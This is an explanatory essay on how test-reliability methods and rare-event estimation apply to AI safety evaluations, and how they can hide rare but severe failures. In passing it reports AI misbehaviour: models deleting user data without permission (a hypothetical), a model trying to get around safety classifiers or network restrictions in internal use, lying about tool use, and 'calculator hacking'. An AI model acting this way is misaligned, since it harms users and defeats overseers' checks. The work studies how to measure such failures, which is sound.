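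A more constructive response was to stop using the number of passes as the measure. The Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model of item response theory, converts the number of passes into an estimate of the trait. In *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?* (Rasch Measurement Transactions, 1996), Linacre simulated 1,000 groups of 114 people taking a 40-item test. Unlike Tucker, he kept the items the same and varied the spread of ability within each group, from almost none to very large.

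As the groups became more varied, the reliability of the raw scores kept rising, but their validity began to fall once the standard deviation of ability passed 2 on the model's scale. The validity of the Rasch estimates kept rising until the standard deviation reached 3. When everyone answers the same items, the Rasch model ranks people exactly as raw scores do, so the improvement comes from stretching the ends of the scale, where a difference of one or two passes can represent a large difference in ability. Stretching can't help with people who pass every item. Linacre had to assign them an arbitrary value, and very varied groups contained enough of them to lower validity again.

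### Choosing items that agree

Psychologists also use "attenuation paradox" for another problem, in which a test becomes more consistent by covering less. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* with a quiz on health. They had 520 people's answers to 241 questions in five areas, and used a search algorithm to build three 75-question tests, one chosen for consistency, one for breadth of content and one for a balance of the two.

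In the consistent version, 12 of the 15 questions on healthy behaviour were about nutrition, and several had the answer "vitamin C". It had no questions on drug use or personal hygiene. The broad version covered both, along with fitness and nutrition, but its questions correlated with one another at only 0.05 on average, against 0.28 in the consistent version. A standard index of consistency for the whole test was 0.69 for the consistent version, 0.38 for the broad one and 0.63 for the balanced one. So the algorithm kept most of the consistency when it also had to preserve breadth, although the balanced version still leaned towards nutrition.

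Steger and colleagues had no separate measure of health to check whether the broader test was more useful. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017) did have such a measure, a diagnosis from a clinical interview. Their paper, *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, compares two ways of choosing five of ten items from a depression questionnaire that 242 patients had answered. One maximized Cronbach's alpha, the most common estimate of reliability, which depends on how strongly the items correlate with one another. The other maximized the correlation between the total score and the diagnosis.

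| Items chosen for | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Prediction | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The two sets had only one item in common. The predictive set included the item with the weakest correlation with the diagnosis, because it added information that the others lacked. The predictive set correlated with the diagnosis at 0.40, the same as the full 20-item questionnaire. However, Smits and colleagues appear to have chosen and scored the items on the same patients, so part of the predictive set's advantage may be luck.

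If all the items vary equally, the formula behind this result is

validity = (sum of the items' correlations with the outcome) / √(sum of all correlations among the items, counting each item's correlation of 1 with itself)

Agreement between items makes the denominator larger, so an item that repeats the others adds less than one that predicts the outcome equally well for a different reason. In slides for the Personality Project, a research website, Revelle and Garner (2024) make a similar case for broad scales, comparing their use to fishing with nets rather than spears.

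Smits and colleagues expect the same narrowing when developers choose items with item response theory, because items with high discrimination tend to correlate with the rest. They cite a set of depression questions whose developers left out physical symptoms such as loss of appetite because these did not fit the model. Older questionnaires, written from expert knowledge, were more sensitive to changes in patients' condition.

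### What carries over to AI evaluations

Tucker's version of the paradox probably does little harm to AI evaluations. It requires many nearly identical items of similar difficulty, as in a benchmark made by changing a few words in one template. More varied safety benchmarks seem to be some way from the point where validity starts to fall. Spagliardi and colleagues' six random AIR-Bench prompts correlated at 0.73 with the full ranking, and six of Tucker's items would correlate that strongly with the trait if r were 0.5. The comparison is rough because AIR-Bench prompts vary in difficulty. But with six items, validity does not start to fall until r is nearly 0.9, so very short tests are also less exposed to the paradox than long ones.

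Lord's warning about averages is more relevant, because a safety benchmark may correlate well with safety across a wide range of models but fail to separate the safest few. His remedy, using harder items, works when safety is a matter of degree and harder requests cause more failures. It helps less with a failure that occurs on one run in a thousand, because the evaluator may not know of any harder item that would make it common.

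The loss of rare failures is closer to the problem Steger and colleagues describe than to Tucker's. All of Tucker's items measure the right trait, and a developer can repair the test by varying their difficulty. But if evaluators remove the only items that reveal a behaviour, no scoring method can detect it.

Suppose a developer has three safety scores for each model. Two come from refusal benchmarks. They correlate with each other at 0.8, and each correlates with serious incidents in use at 0.4. The third comes from a test of whether agents delete data without permission. It correlates with incidents at 0.3 but not with the refusal scores. By the formula above, the two refusal scores together have an alpha of 0.89 and correlate with incidents at 0.42. One refusal score plus the deletion score has an alpha of zero and correlates with incidents at 0.49. A developer who chose the pair with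 the higher alpha would drop the deletion test and predict incidents less well.

Rarity makes this worse. Suppose half of all models fail a typical refusal item and 2% fail the deletion item. Even if every model that deletes the data also fails the refusal item, the two items correlate at only 0.14. Two refusal items that half of the models fail can have a correlation as high as 1. An evaluator who keeps the items that correlate best with the rest will therefore tend to drop the deletion item, even if it works perfectly. The two-parameter model avoids this penalty in principle because it estimates difficulty and discrimination separately. But with 100 AI models, it would have only two failures from which to estimate the deletion item's discrimination.

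How much narrowing happens in AI evaluation probably depends on what the benchmark covers. On the knowledge benchmarks that Hofmann and colleagues studied, adaptive selection improved both consistency and validity, which makes sense if the questions mostly draw on one broad ability. Safety seems less uniform, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three traits to describe it. They estimated discrimination separately within each benchmark, so a large refusal benchmark could not outweigh a small one on another subject, but an unusual behaviour within a single benchmark could still be outweighed by the rest of that benchmark. *To Check or Not to Check?* (2023), a comment on a checklist for questionnaire developers, warns that reliability and validity often conflict when a test has several facets that differ in reliability.

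Evaluators can also overlook a behaviour because every model shares it. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word is the name of a different colour. Almost any experiment will show the effect, but a person's score on one occasion poorly predicts their score on the next. *Reliability and statistical power* (2026) calls such cases the "reliability paradox", which is distinct from the attenuation paradox. A trick that makes every model about 30 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests would likewise be easy to demonstrate but nearly useless for ranking models, so its reliability would be low however dangerous it was.

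AI evaluators can measure a test's reliability more directly than psychologists can. Cronbach's alpha can badly underestimate the reliability of a varied test, and Smits and colleagues show that it can be zero when the true reliability is 0.8. Psychologists can instead give the same test twice, but people remember their earlier answers. A language model without stored memory does not, so evaluators can repeat an item many times and measure its reliability directly, whether or not it correlates with other items. The deletion test could therefore prove highly reliable without correlating with the refusal scores, as long as the models that delete data do so on most runs. If they do so on one run in a hundred, different runs will flag different models as dangerous.

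## How reliability weighting discounts a rare failure, with numbers

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 prompts for two kinds of failure. Behaviour A, which is mild, is being rude to the user. Behaviour B, which is serious, is deleting the user's files without permission. On each of 100 prompts, the model does A with probability 0.9. On each of ten other prompts, it does B with probability 0.05. It never does either on any other prompt. These invented numbers illustrate what worries critics of reliability weighting.

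If the evaluator runs each prompt once, the model will be rude about 90 times. B will occur 0.5 times on average, and there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that it won't occur at all.

### The reliability of A and B

With several models, reliability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between the models. With only one model, evaluators can compare prompts instead, and ask whether a second run would pick out the same prompts as the first:

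reliability = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance between runs of the same prompt)

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting this ratio, called the intraclass correlation, alongside an AI agent's accuracy. If a failure counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the calculation for A and B is:

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
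|---|---|---|
| Average failure probability | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| Variance between prompts | 0.1 × 0.9² − 0.09² = 0.0729 | 0.01 × 0.05² − 0.0005² = 0.00002475 |
| Variance between runs | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.000475 |
| Reliability of a single run | 0.89 | 0.05 |

An evaluator who weights each behaviour in proportion to its reliability therefore gives A about 18 times the weight of B. If one deletion does as much harm as 100 rude replies, B accounts for 36% of the expected harm on this test before the weighting, but only 3% after it.

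B's low reliability has little to do with how few prompts it affects. If a share f of the prompts can trigger a failure, each with probability p, the ratio simplifies to

reliability = p(1 − f) / (1 − fp)

When a failure is uncommon (f is small), its single-run reliability is close to its failure probability, p. If the model deleted files on the same ten prompts with probability 0.9, B's reliability would be 0.90, slightly higher than A's.

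Mustahsan and colleagues call reliability below 0.5 poor and reliability of 0.75 or more good. They ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. It answered 6.6% correctly, with a reliability of 0.304. A model that could solve five of the 26 questions, each about a third of the time, would produce roughly these figures. So rare successes look unreliable for the same reason rare failures do.

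They add that a low value means evaluators need more runs, not necessarily that the benchmark is bad. But they advise developers replacing one part of an agent with another to trust an accuracy gain only if reliability rises too. That rule would work badly for safety fixes. A fix that cut the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.05 would prevent most of the rudeness but would also lower A's reliability from 0.89 to 0.05.

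Scoring failures by severity makes the problem worse. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran 432 configurations of a science agent five times on each of four tasks. They point out that rare but severe failures inflate the variance between runs far out of proportion to their frequency, because the calculation squares each deviation. If the evaluator in the example combines A and B into one score and counts every failure as one point, the score's reliability is 0.88. It falls to 0.57 if a deletion counts as ten points, and to 0.06 if a deletion counts as 100. An evaluator who chose the most reliable of these three scoring rules would therefore choose the one that ignores severity.

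Wiedmann and colleagues dealt with this by reporting how often a completed run failed to make a genuine attempt at the task, and separately measuring variation among the genuine attempts. The failures they counted were things like using the wrong scientific model, not harmful acts, but a safety evaluator could also report the rare failure as a separate figure.

### What more runs can fix

Averaging n runs of each prompt leaves the variance between prompts unchanged and divides the variance between runs by n. If r is the reliability of one run, this gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

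reliability of n runs = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Runs per prompt | Reliability of A | Reliability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.84 |

With 100 runs per prompt, A gets only 1.2 times the weight of B. A supporter of reliability weighting can fairly say that the problem was too few runs, since the method discounts B only slightly once the evaluator has measured it properly.

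The difficulty is that the evaluator doesn't know in advance which ten prompts matter, so running every prompt 100 times takes 100,000 runs. B needs 77 runs per prompt to reach a reliability of 0.8, and a failure with a probability of one in a thousand would need about 4,000. For comparison, Wiedmann and colleagues needed about six runs per configuration to reach 0.8 on three of their tasks combined.

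Sensible advice about how to divide a fixed number of runs also makes B easier to discount. Mustahsan and colleagues show that an average score is most precise when evaluators use as many items as possible and run each only a few times. In their example, 100 items with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten items with 40 runs each. B is no less likely to turn up somewhere when the runs are spread out, but no single item gets enough runs for B to look consistent.

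A minimum standard of reliability would exclude evaluations that fell below it, instead of only discounting them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80 for agent evaluations, and warns that they may become "compliance checkboxes". The thresholds apply to alpha, a different coefficient, but as a rough guide, B would need 45 runs per prompt to reach 0.70.

More repetition doesn't help if judges disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI answers about mental health and disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. For ratings of boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the reliability of a single expert was 0.087, and averaging all three raised it only to 0.22, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, a large enough panel would reach 0.8, but its average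 would still hide a real dispute about what AI should do. Weighting by agreement between judges would discount these items even if the model gave the same answer every time. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that evaluators should respond to results like these by defining more clearly what the test should measure, rather than giving up on measuring it.

### Failures that few models share

A failure can also lose influence because few models have it, even if those models fail on every run. One reason is the formula for Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination. Using the share of models that pass as P gives a rough average over models of 0.25a² for an item that half of them fail and 0.0099a² for an item that 1% fail. If both items have the same discrimination, the rare failure has about 1/25 of the information. The exact ratio depends on how the trait is distributed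 across models, and is closer to 1/15 if that distribution is normal and the items have very high discrimination.

Selecting items by correlation has a similar effect, as the earlier example of the deletion test showed. If a share p of models fail a rare item and a larger share q fail a common one, the highest correlation the two items can have is

√[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the correlation between the two items can be at most 0.10. If evaluators instead correlate the rare item with a total score, the ceiling rises to about 0.27, assuming the scores are normally distributed. Even then, an item that perfectly identified the worst 1% of models would look worse than a mediocre item that half of all models fail.

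A good reply to the point about Fisher information is that a rare item is informative about the least safe models. Like any item, it is most informative about models with an even chance of failing it, so an adaptive test will tend to choose it once the estimate of θ is low enough. An evaluator who wants to identify the least safe 1% of models should use it from the start, just as Lord recommended very hard items for choosing a scholarship winner.

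This works if the models that fail the item are also less safe in general, but not for a model that is safe in every other respect. If the item has a = 2 and the model is three units above its difficulty, the item's information is only about 0.01, compared with a maximum of 1, so an adaptive test is very unlikely to include it. Yet a deletion by a model that people trust could do more damage than one by a model they already avoid.

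Evaluators can require a test to include easy items. Spagliardi and colleagues built short fixed tests by taking items in turn from four bands of difficulty, and compared them with tests built by the same method without the bands. At the smallest sizes they report, the banded tests ranked models less accurately on three of the six benchmarks and more accurately on the other three. Covering all four bands therefore seems to sacrifice little ranking accuracy. But each band holds a quarter of the benchmark's items, so a short test can still leave out the one that would reveal a rare failure.

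A shortened test may also miss high-risk models even when it covers every type of risk. *MemRiskBench* (2026), which evaluates agents on long tasks, tested a sampling method that kept every risk type represented. The resulting ranking correlated with the full test's ranking at 0.698, but the method scored only 0.345 for detecting high-risk models. The method does not weight by reliability, so this result is evidence about short tests in general. It suggests that evaluators who shorten a safety test should check both that it ranks models correctly and that it still detects the high-risk ones.

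### Where published evaluations weight by reliability

None of the evaluations discussed here multiplies its results by the coefficient that gives B a weight of 0.05. The closest match is OpenAI's bug bounty, which requires an attack to work at least half the time. A failure as consistent as A would qualify, but B would not.

Safety researchers more often favour items that separate models. Scoring by discrimination and choosing items by Fisher information are both forms of reliability weighting, because classical reliability depends on differences between models. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a pipeline that selects image-question pairs partly by how well they spread out models' safety scores, and also favours pairs that draw out obviously harmful answers and cover diverse scenarios. The diversity criterion protects unusual items somewhat, but an item that makes one model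 fail occasionally would do badly on the other two.

The extreme case is to remove items on which all the models get the same result, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. This removes items that every model fails as well as items that every model passes, since neither kind affects a ranking. But an item that every model fails gives perfectly consistent results and may reveal a weakness in every product on the market. If a test of 1,000 items had 20 that every model failed, removing them would take 20 failures off every model's record.

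Removing unanimous items is riskier when each model has only one run. Suppose each of 192 models has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing an item. The chance that all of them pass on a single run is 83%, and if they do, the filter discards the item as uninformative.

Spagliardi and colleagues used a slightly broader filter for their fixed tests, discarding items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. If one model out of M fails an item, the variance is

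(1/M) × (1 − 1/M)

The variance of an item that only one model fails is 0.0101 with 98 models and just under 0.01 with 99, so the cutoff would drop such an item only if there were at least 99 models. The study's benchmarks had between 29 and 82, so the filter removed only items that every model passed or every model failed. The same cutoff would do more harm in a larger study. With 192 models it would remove every item that only one model fails, and with 1,000 it would remove items that as many as ten fail.

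Items that meet the cutoff can still be left out in the selection that follows. One method Spagliardi and colleagues tried ranks items by entropy, a measure of how evenly the models divide between passing and failing. An item that 1% of models fail has about 1/12 of the entropy of one that half fail, so it would be among the last added to a short test.

Evaluators apply the same reasoning to whole benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company stopped reporting one test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases, so the test gave little signal to distinguish them. Anthropic replaced it with a more realistic test that also covers agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, so selecting for signal probably made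 rare failures easier to find in this case.

### Practices that only resemble it

Some other common practices can hide a rare failure without giving consistent items more weight.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per model and item at temperature zero. If a model's safe answer is much more probable than its unsafe one, temperature zero will nearly always produce the safe one, and the evaluator will record a pass, leaving no failure for the weighting to discount. Even at this setting, results were not fully repeatable. When the researchers collected answers again, a model's results typically changed on 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another, where small changes in wording could move the score past a threshold.

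Prompt injection benchmarks often start from attacks that people have already used successfully. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions to collect them. For the new test in Anthropic's system card, the evaluators kept 1,130 attacks that showed "high transferability across target models". This favors attacks that work across models, while B's problem is inconsistency between runs of one model. The two can overlap, because an attack that works one time in five on every model will appear to transfer poorly, even though all the models are vulnerable to it.

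Results from an earlier competition suggest that selecting for transfer makes a test harder. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, without requiring them to transfer, and tried them all on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Opus 4.5. A transfer filter would therefore tend to keep attacks that work on strong models, but it could lose an attack that exploits a peculiarity of one model. Dziemian and colleagues also found that attacks did not always work again on the same model, and a filter that required them to do so would be reliability weighting.

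*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an older Gray Swan benchmark that used a stricter AI judge to filter successful attacks, then sampled up to five for each behaviour and model. The filter was meant to improve the quality of the attacks. It can also remove borderline failures, but it doesn't depend on how often an attack works.

Methods that shorten a benchmark by removing near-duplicates select for variety, so they could in principle protect unusual items. However, *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), which proposes one such method, warns that aggressive pruning may omit "rare but important capabilities" and that this matters especially for safety.

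Reporting a median is perhaps the easiest practice to confuse with reliability weighting, because it also discards unusual results. Anthropic tested whether a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training could run a social media influence campaign. It gave the model eight attempts at each scenario on the hardest setting and reported the median score. That median would have been the same however high the three best attempts scored, even though a real operator could keep trying until a campaign went well.

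More runs solve the problem with reliability weighting but not this one. With enough runs per prompt, the median would be "failure" on all 100 of A's prompts and "no failure" on all ten of B's. The evaluator would report a rate of 10% for A, slightly too high, and zero for B.

Other results in the same system card show what a median would have hidden. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. The median would have been zero in every scenario, but Anthropic also reported that the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40. Anthropic reported rare failures in internal use separately too. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, the model had tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to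 access a service illegitimately.

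## The third position: estimate how probable each failure is

People who hold the third position try to estimate the small probability of a rare failure. They still count a failure that occurs inconsistently, but they don't make it the headline result just because it happened once.

The model in the earlier example is rude on 9% of runs and deletes files on 0.05%. With ten runs per prompt, the deletions have a reliability of 0.34, so reliability weighting would cut their influence to about a third. But in those 10,000 runs the evaluator should see about five deletions, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.12% for the deletion rate. If a deletion does as much harm as 100 rude replies, deletions account for about 15% to 56% of the expected harm. The shortage of data widens the range but doesn't push the estimate towards zero.

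Red-teamers, who search for prompts that make a model misbehave, can show that a failure is possible without learning how often it happens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue that frequency is what matters for safe deployment. If a billion people run AI agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. Estimating a failure's frequency doesn't prevent it, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes its estimator as diagnostic rather than defensive.

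### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method is to run the model many times and count the failures. Often the count is zero, which doesn't mean that the probability is zero. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, an evaluator can say the probability of failure is probably below 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious version that allows for error in both directions and gives a bound of about 3.7/n.

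If the evaluator in the example runs each of the 1,000 prompts once and sees no deletions, then by the rule of three, the deletion rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, deletions would do more than three times as much harm as the rudeness, so the test doesn't rule out deletions as the more harmful failure.

An estimate based on a few failures is also imprecise. Ten failures in 10,000 runs are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. An evaluator needs about 100 failures, and so about a million runs, to estimate a probability of one in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10%. The runs also have to be independent and come from the situations the evaluator cares about.

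### Importance sampling

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of runs by sampling from a different model. They make an unsafe version of the model they want to test, collect answers from that version, and correct for how much more often it fails. The estimate of the failure probability on a given prompt is

(1/k) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] h(x)

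The sum runs over k answers from the unsafe version. For each answer x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version writes it, p(x) is the probability that the original model writes it, and h(x) is 1 if the judge calls it a failure and 0 otherwise. Evaluators can calculate p and q because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

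Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives the same answer with probability 0.2. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 1/2,000. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the evaluator will see about 100 harmful answers, and the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Sampling the original model directly would take 1.25 million runs to reach the same precision.

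In practice, the reduction in samples is smaller because there are many harmful answers and their weights differ. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

To build the unsafe version, they recorded a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gave them a direction associated with refusing, which they partly removed while the model wrote its answer. Removing too little left failures rare, while removing too much produced answers that the original would almost never write and made the weights erratic. They therefore kept the unsafe version closer to the original, either by blending the two models' token probabilities or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings automatically,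 using a tenth of the prompts.

In a test of this method on 313 harmful requests and five open models, estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 plain runs. But the comparison leaves out requests for which the plain runs produced no failures, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion.

Importance sampling breaks down when the unsafe version produces a failure much less often than the original does. The method formally requires only that q(x) be above zero wherever p(x) is, which isn't enough in practice. Suppose the original model has another way to fail, also with probability 0.0001, which the unsafe version produces only once in 100,000 answers, so each such answer has a weight of 10. With 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance that the evaluator never sees this failure and reports about 0.0001, half the true total. If it does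 appear, a single answer adds 10/500, or 0.02, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The estimator is correct on average, but nearly every individual estimate is too low. Repeating the procedure ten times would probably give ten similar estimates, so the measurement would look highly reliable even though it was half the true value.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. They add that errors compound over long answers because the weight is a product over all the tokens. A consistent 5% difference per token grows to a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens, and an agent may write far more than 200. They also point out that Angell's method needs examples of the failure to build and tune the unsafe version, and these are hard to get if the failure is very rare.

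The researchers' own method retrains a copy of the model to fail more often. It trains the copy on a smooth proxy for the failure, so training can start before anyone has seen a real one. A penalty limits how far the copy drifts from the original, and it tightens when a few samples start to carry most of the weight in the estimate. The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. For events between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. In tests on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. But the two models tested had only about 0.12 and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were ones the researchers could verify, such as the presence of particular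 tokens, rather than harmful acts.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, not from an unsafe version. At intervals, it shifts the remaining budget towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure. This removes the mismatch between two models, but evaluators still need some way to recognize which partial answers are likely to fail.

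### Sound probability bounds

All these estimates can be wrong by chance. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound that is certain to be below the true failure probability, provided the judge is right.

A model's possible replies to a prompt can be arranged as a tree in which each branch adds one token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability of that partial answer. Once the judge labels a partial answer harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the partial answer's full probability is added to the failure probability. The full tree is too large to explore, but the sum over the harmful branches found so far can never exceed the true failure probability.

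The search follows a direction in the model's activations, much like the one used for steering. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is less useful but still valid.

In one experiment, the researchers asked a small Llama model how to make an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search gave a lower bound of about four in 10 million on the probability of failure. Plain sampling with the same budget found no failures, so its lower bound was zero and its 95% upper bound was 5.2%. That upper bound is more than 100,000 times the search's lower bound. The search's lower bound proves that the model can fail on this prompt, but a developer deciding whether the model is safe enough needs a low upper bound, and the paper still relies on plain sampling to get one.

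### Extreme-value forecasting

The methods so far estimate the probability of failure on one prompt. A deployed model will receive millions of prompts that no evaluator tried, and much of the risk may come from the worst few. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how likely the model is to fail on those few from a much smaller test.

They first estimate the failure probability p for each test prompt and convert it to a score:

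ψ = −log(−log p)

They then look at S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ, and assume that its logarithm follows a straight line among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extend the line. To forecast the worst prompt among n, they set S to 1/n and solve for p, which gives a power law:

−log p = K n^(−c)

where c = −1/a and K is another constant. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same fraction. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so the fraction is 2/3, and the forecast continues as follows:

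| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to study floods and storms. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume their scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line is approximately straight.

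For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the value for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

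Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's failure probability would exceed 0.5. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities with importance sampling, which would remove the need for a fixed sentence.

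*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that the forecast assumes the line stays straight far beyond the tested prompts and the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be the riskiest. The second assumption can fail even if evaluators sample the test fairly from real use. If one prompt in 100 million sets off a dangerous response, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with 10 billion will contain about 100. The highest scores in the test then don't help predict the highest scores in deployment.

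This problem has appeared in tests. The two researchers took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They address this by fine-tuning the model to make the forecast accurate, while blocking any change to a prompt's score that would increase risk. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the median improvement was a factor of 3.3 for the model they use as an example. They prefer forecasting to importance sampling partly because deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even in a test.

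### Rare failures in models that outsiders can only query

Importance sampling and sound bounds require access to a model's weights or token probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the model's replies.

One of the failures they study is an answer of 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes computing power. They start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produced the longest answers. Small random changes to these give 900 more, subject to a rule that keeps the answers above the current cutoff and the prompts in proportion to their original probabilities. They then keep the top 100 of the new group and repeat. Each step moves into the top tenth of the previous group, so the estimate is a product:

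p = 0.1^(m − 1) × share of the last group that reaches the target

where m is the number of groups. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the fourth group reached 20,000 tokens, which gives a probability of about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would have found about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, the probability was about 1.3%.

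This works because an answer can be partway to 20,000 tokens. Partial progress towards deleting a database is harder to define, and if the score is only "deleted" or "not deleted", the method has no intermediate scores to use. The researchers compared their estimates with plain sampling in four setups and found good agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

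### Deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, takes its prompts from real use, whereas most of the prompts in these studies come from benchmarks, other language models or random processes. The researchers sample ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another language model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that fail is the forecast of the new model's failure rate. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way to check the forecast.

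They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Before GPT-5.4 came out, they registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts. They checked the forecasts against real conversations with GPT-5.4, which made up about 700,000 of the 1.3 million.

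Across the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies, show how much the accuracy varied:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
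| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT environment. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

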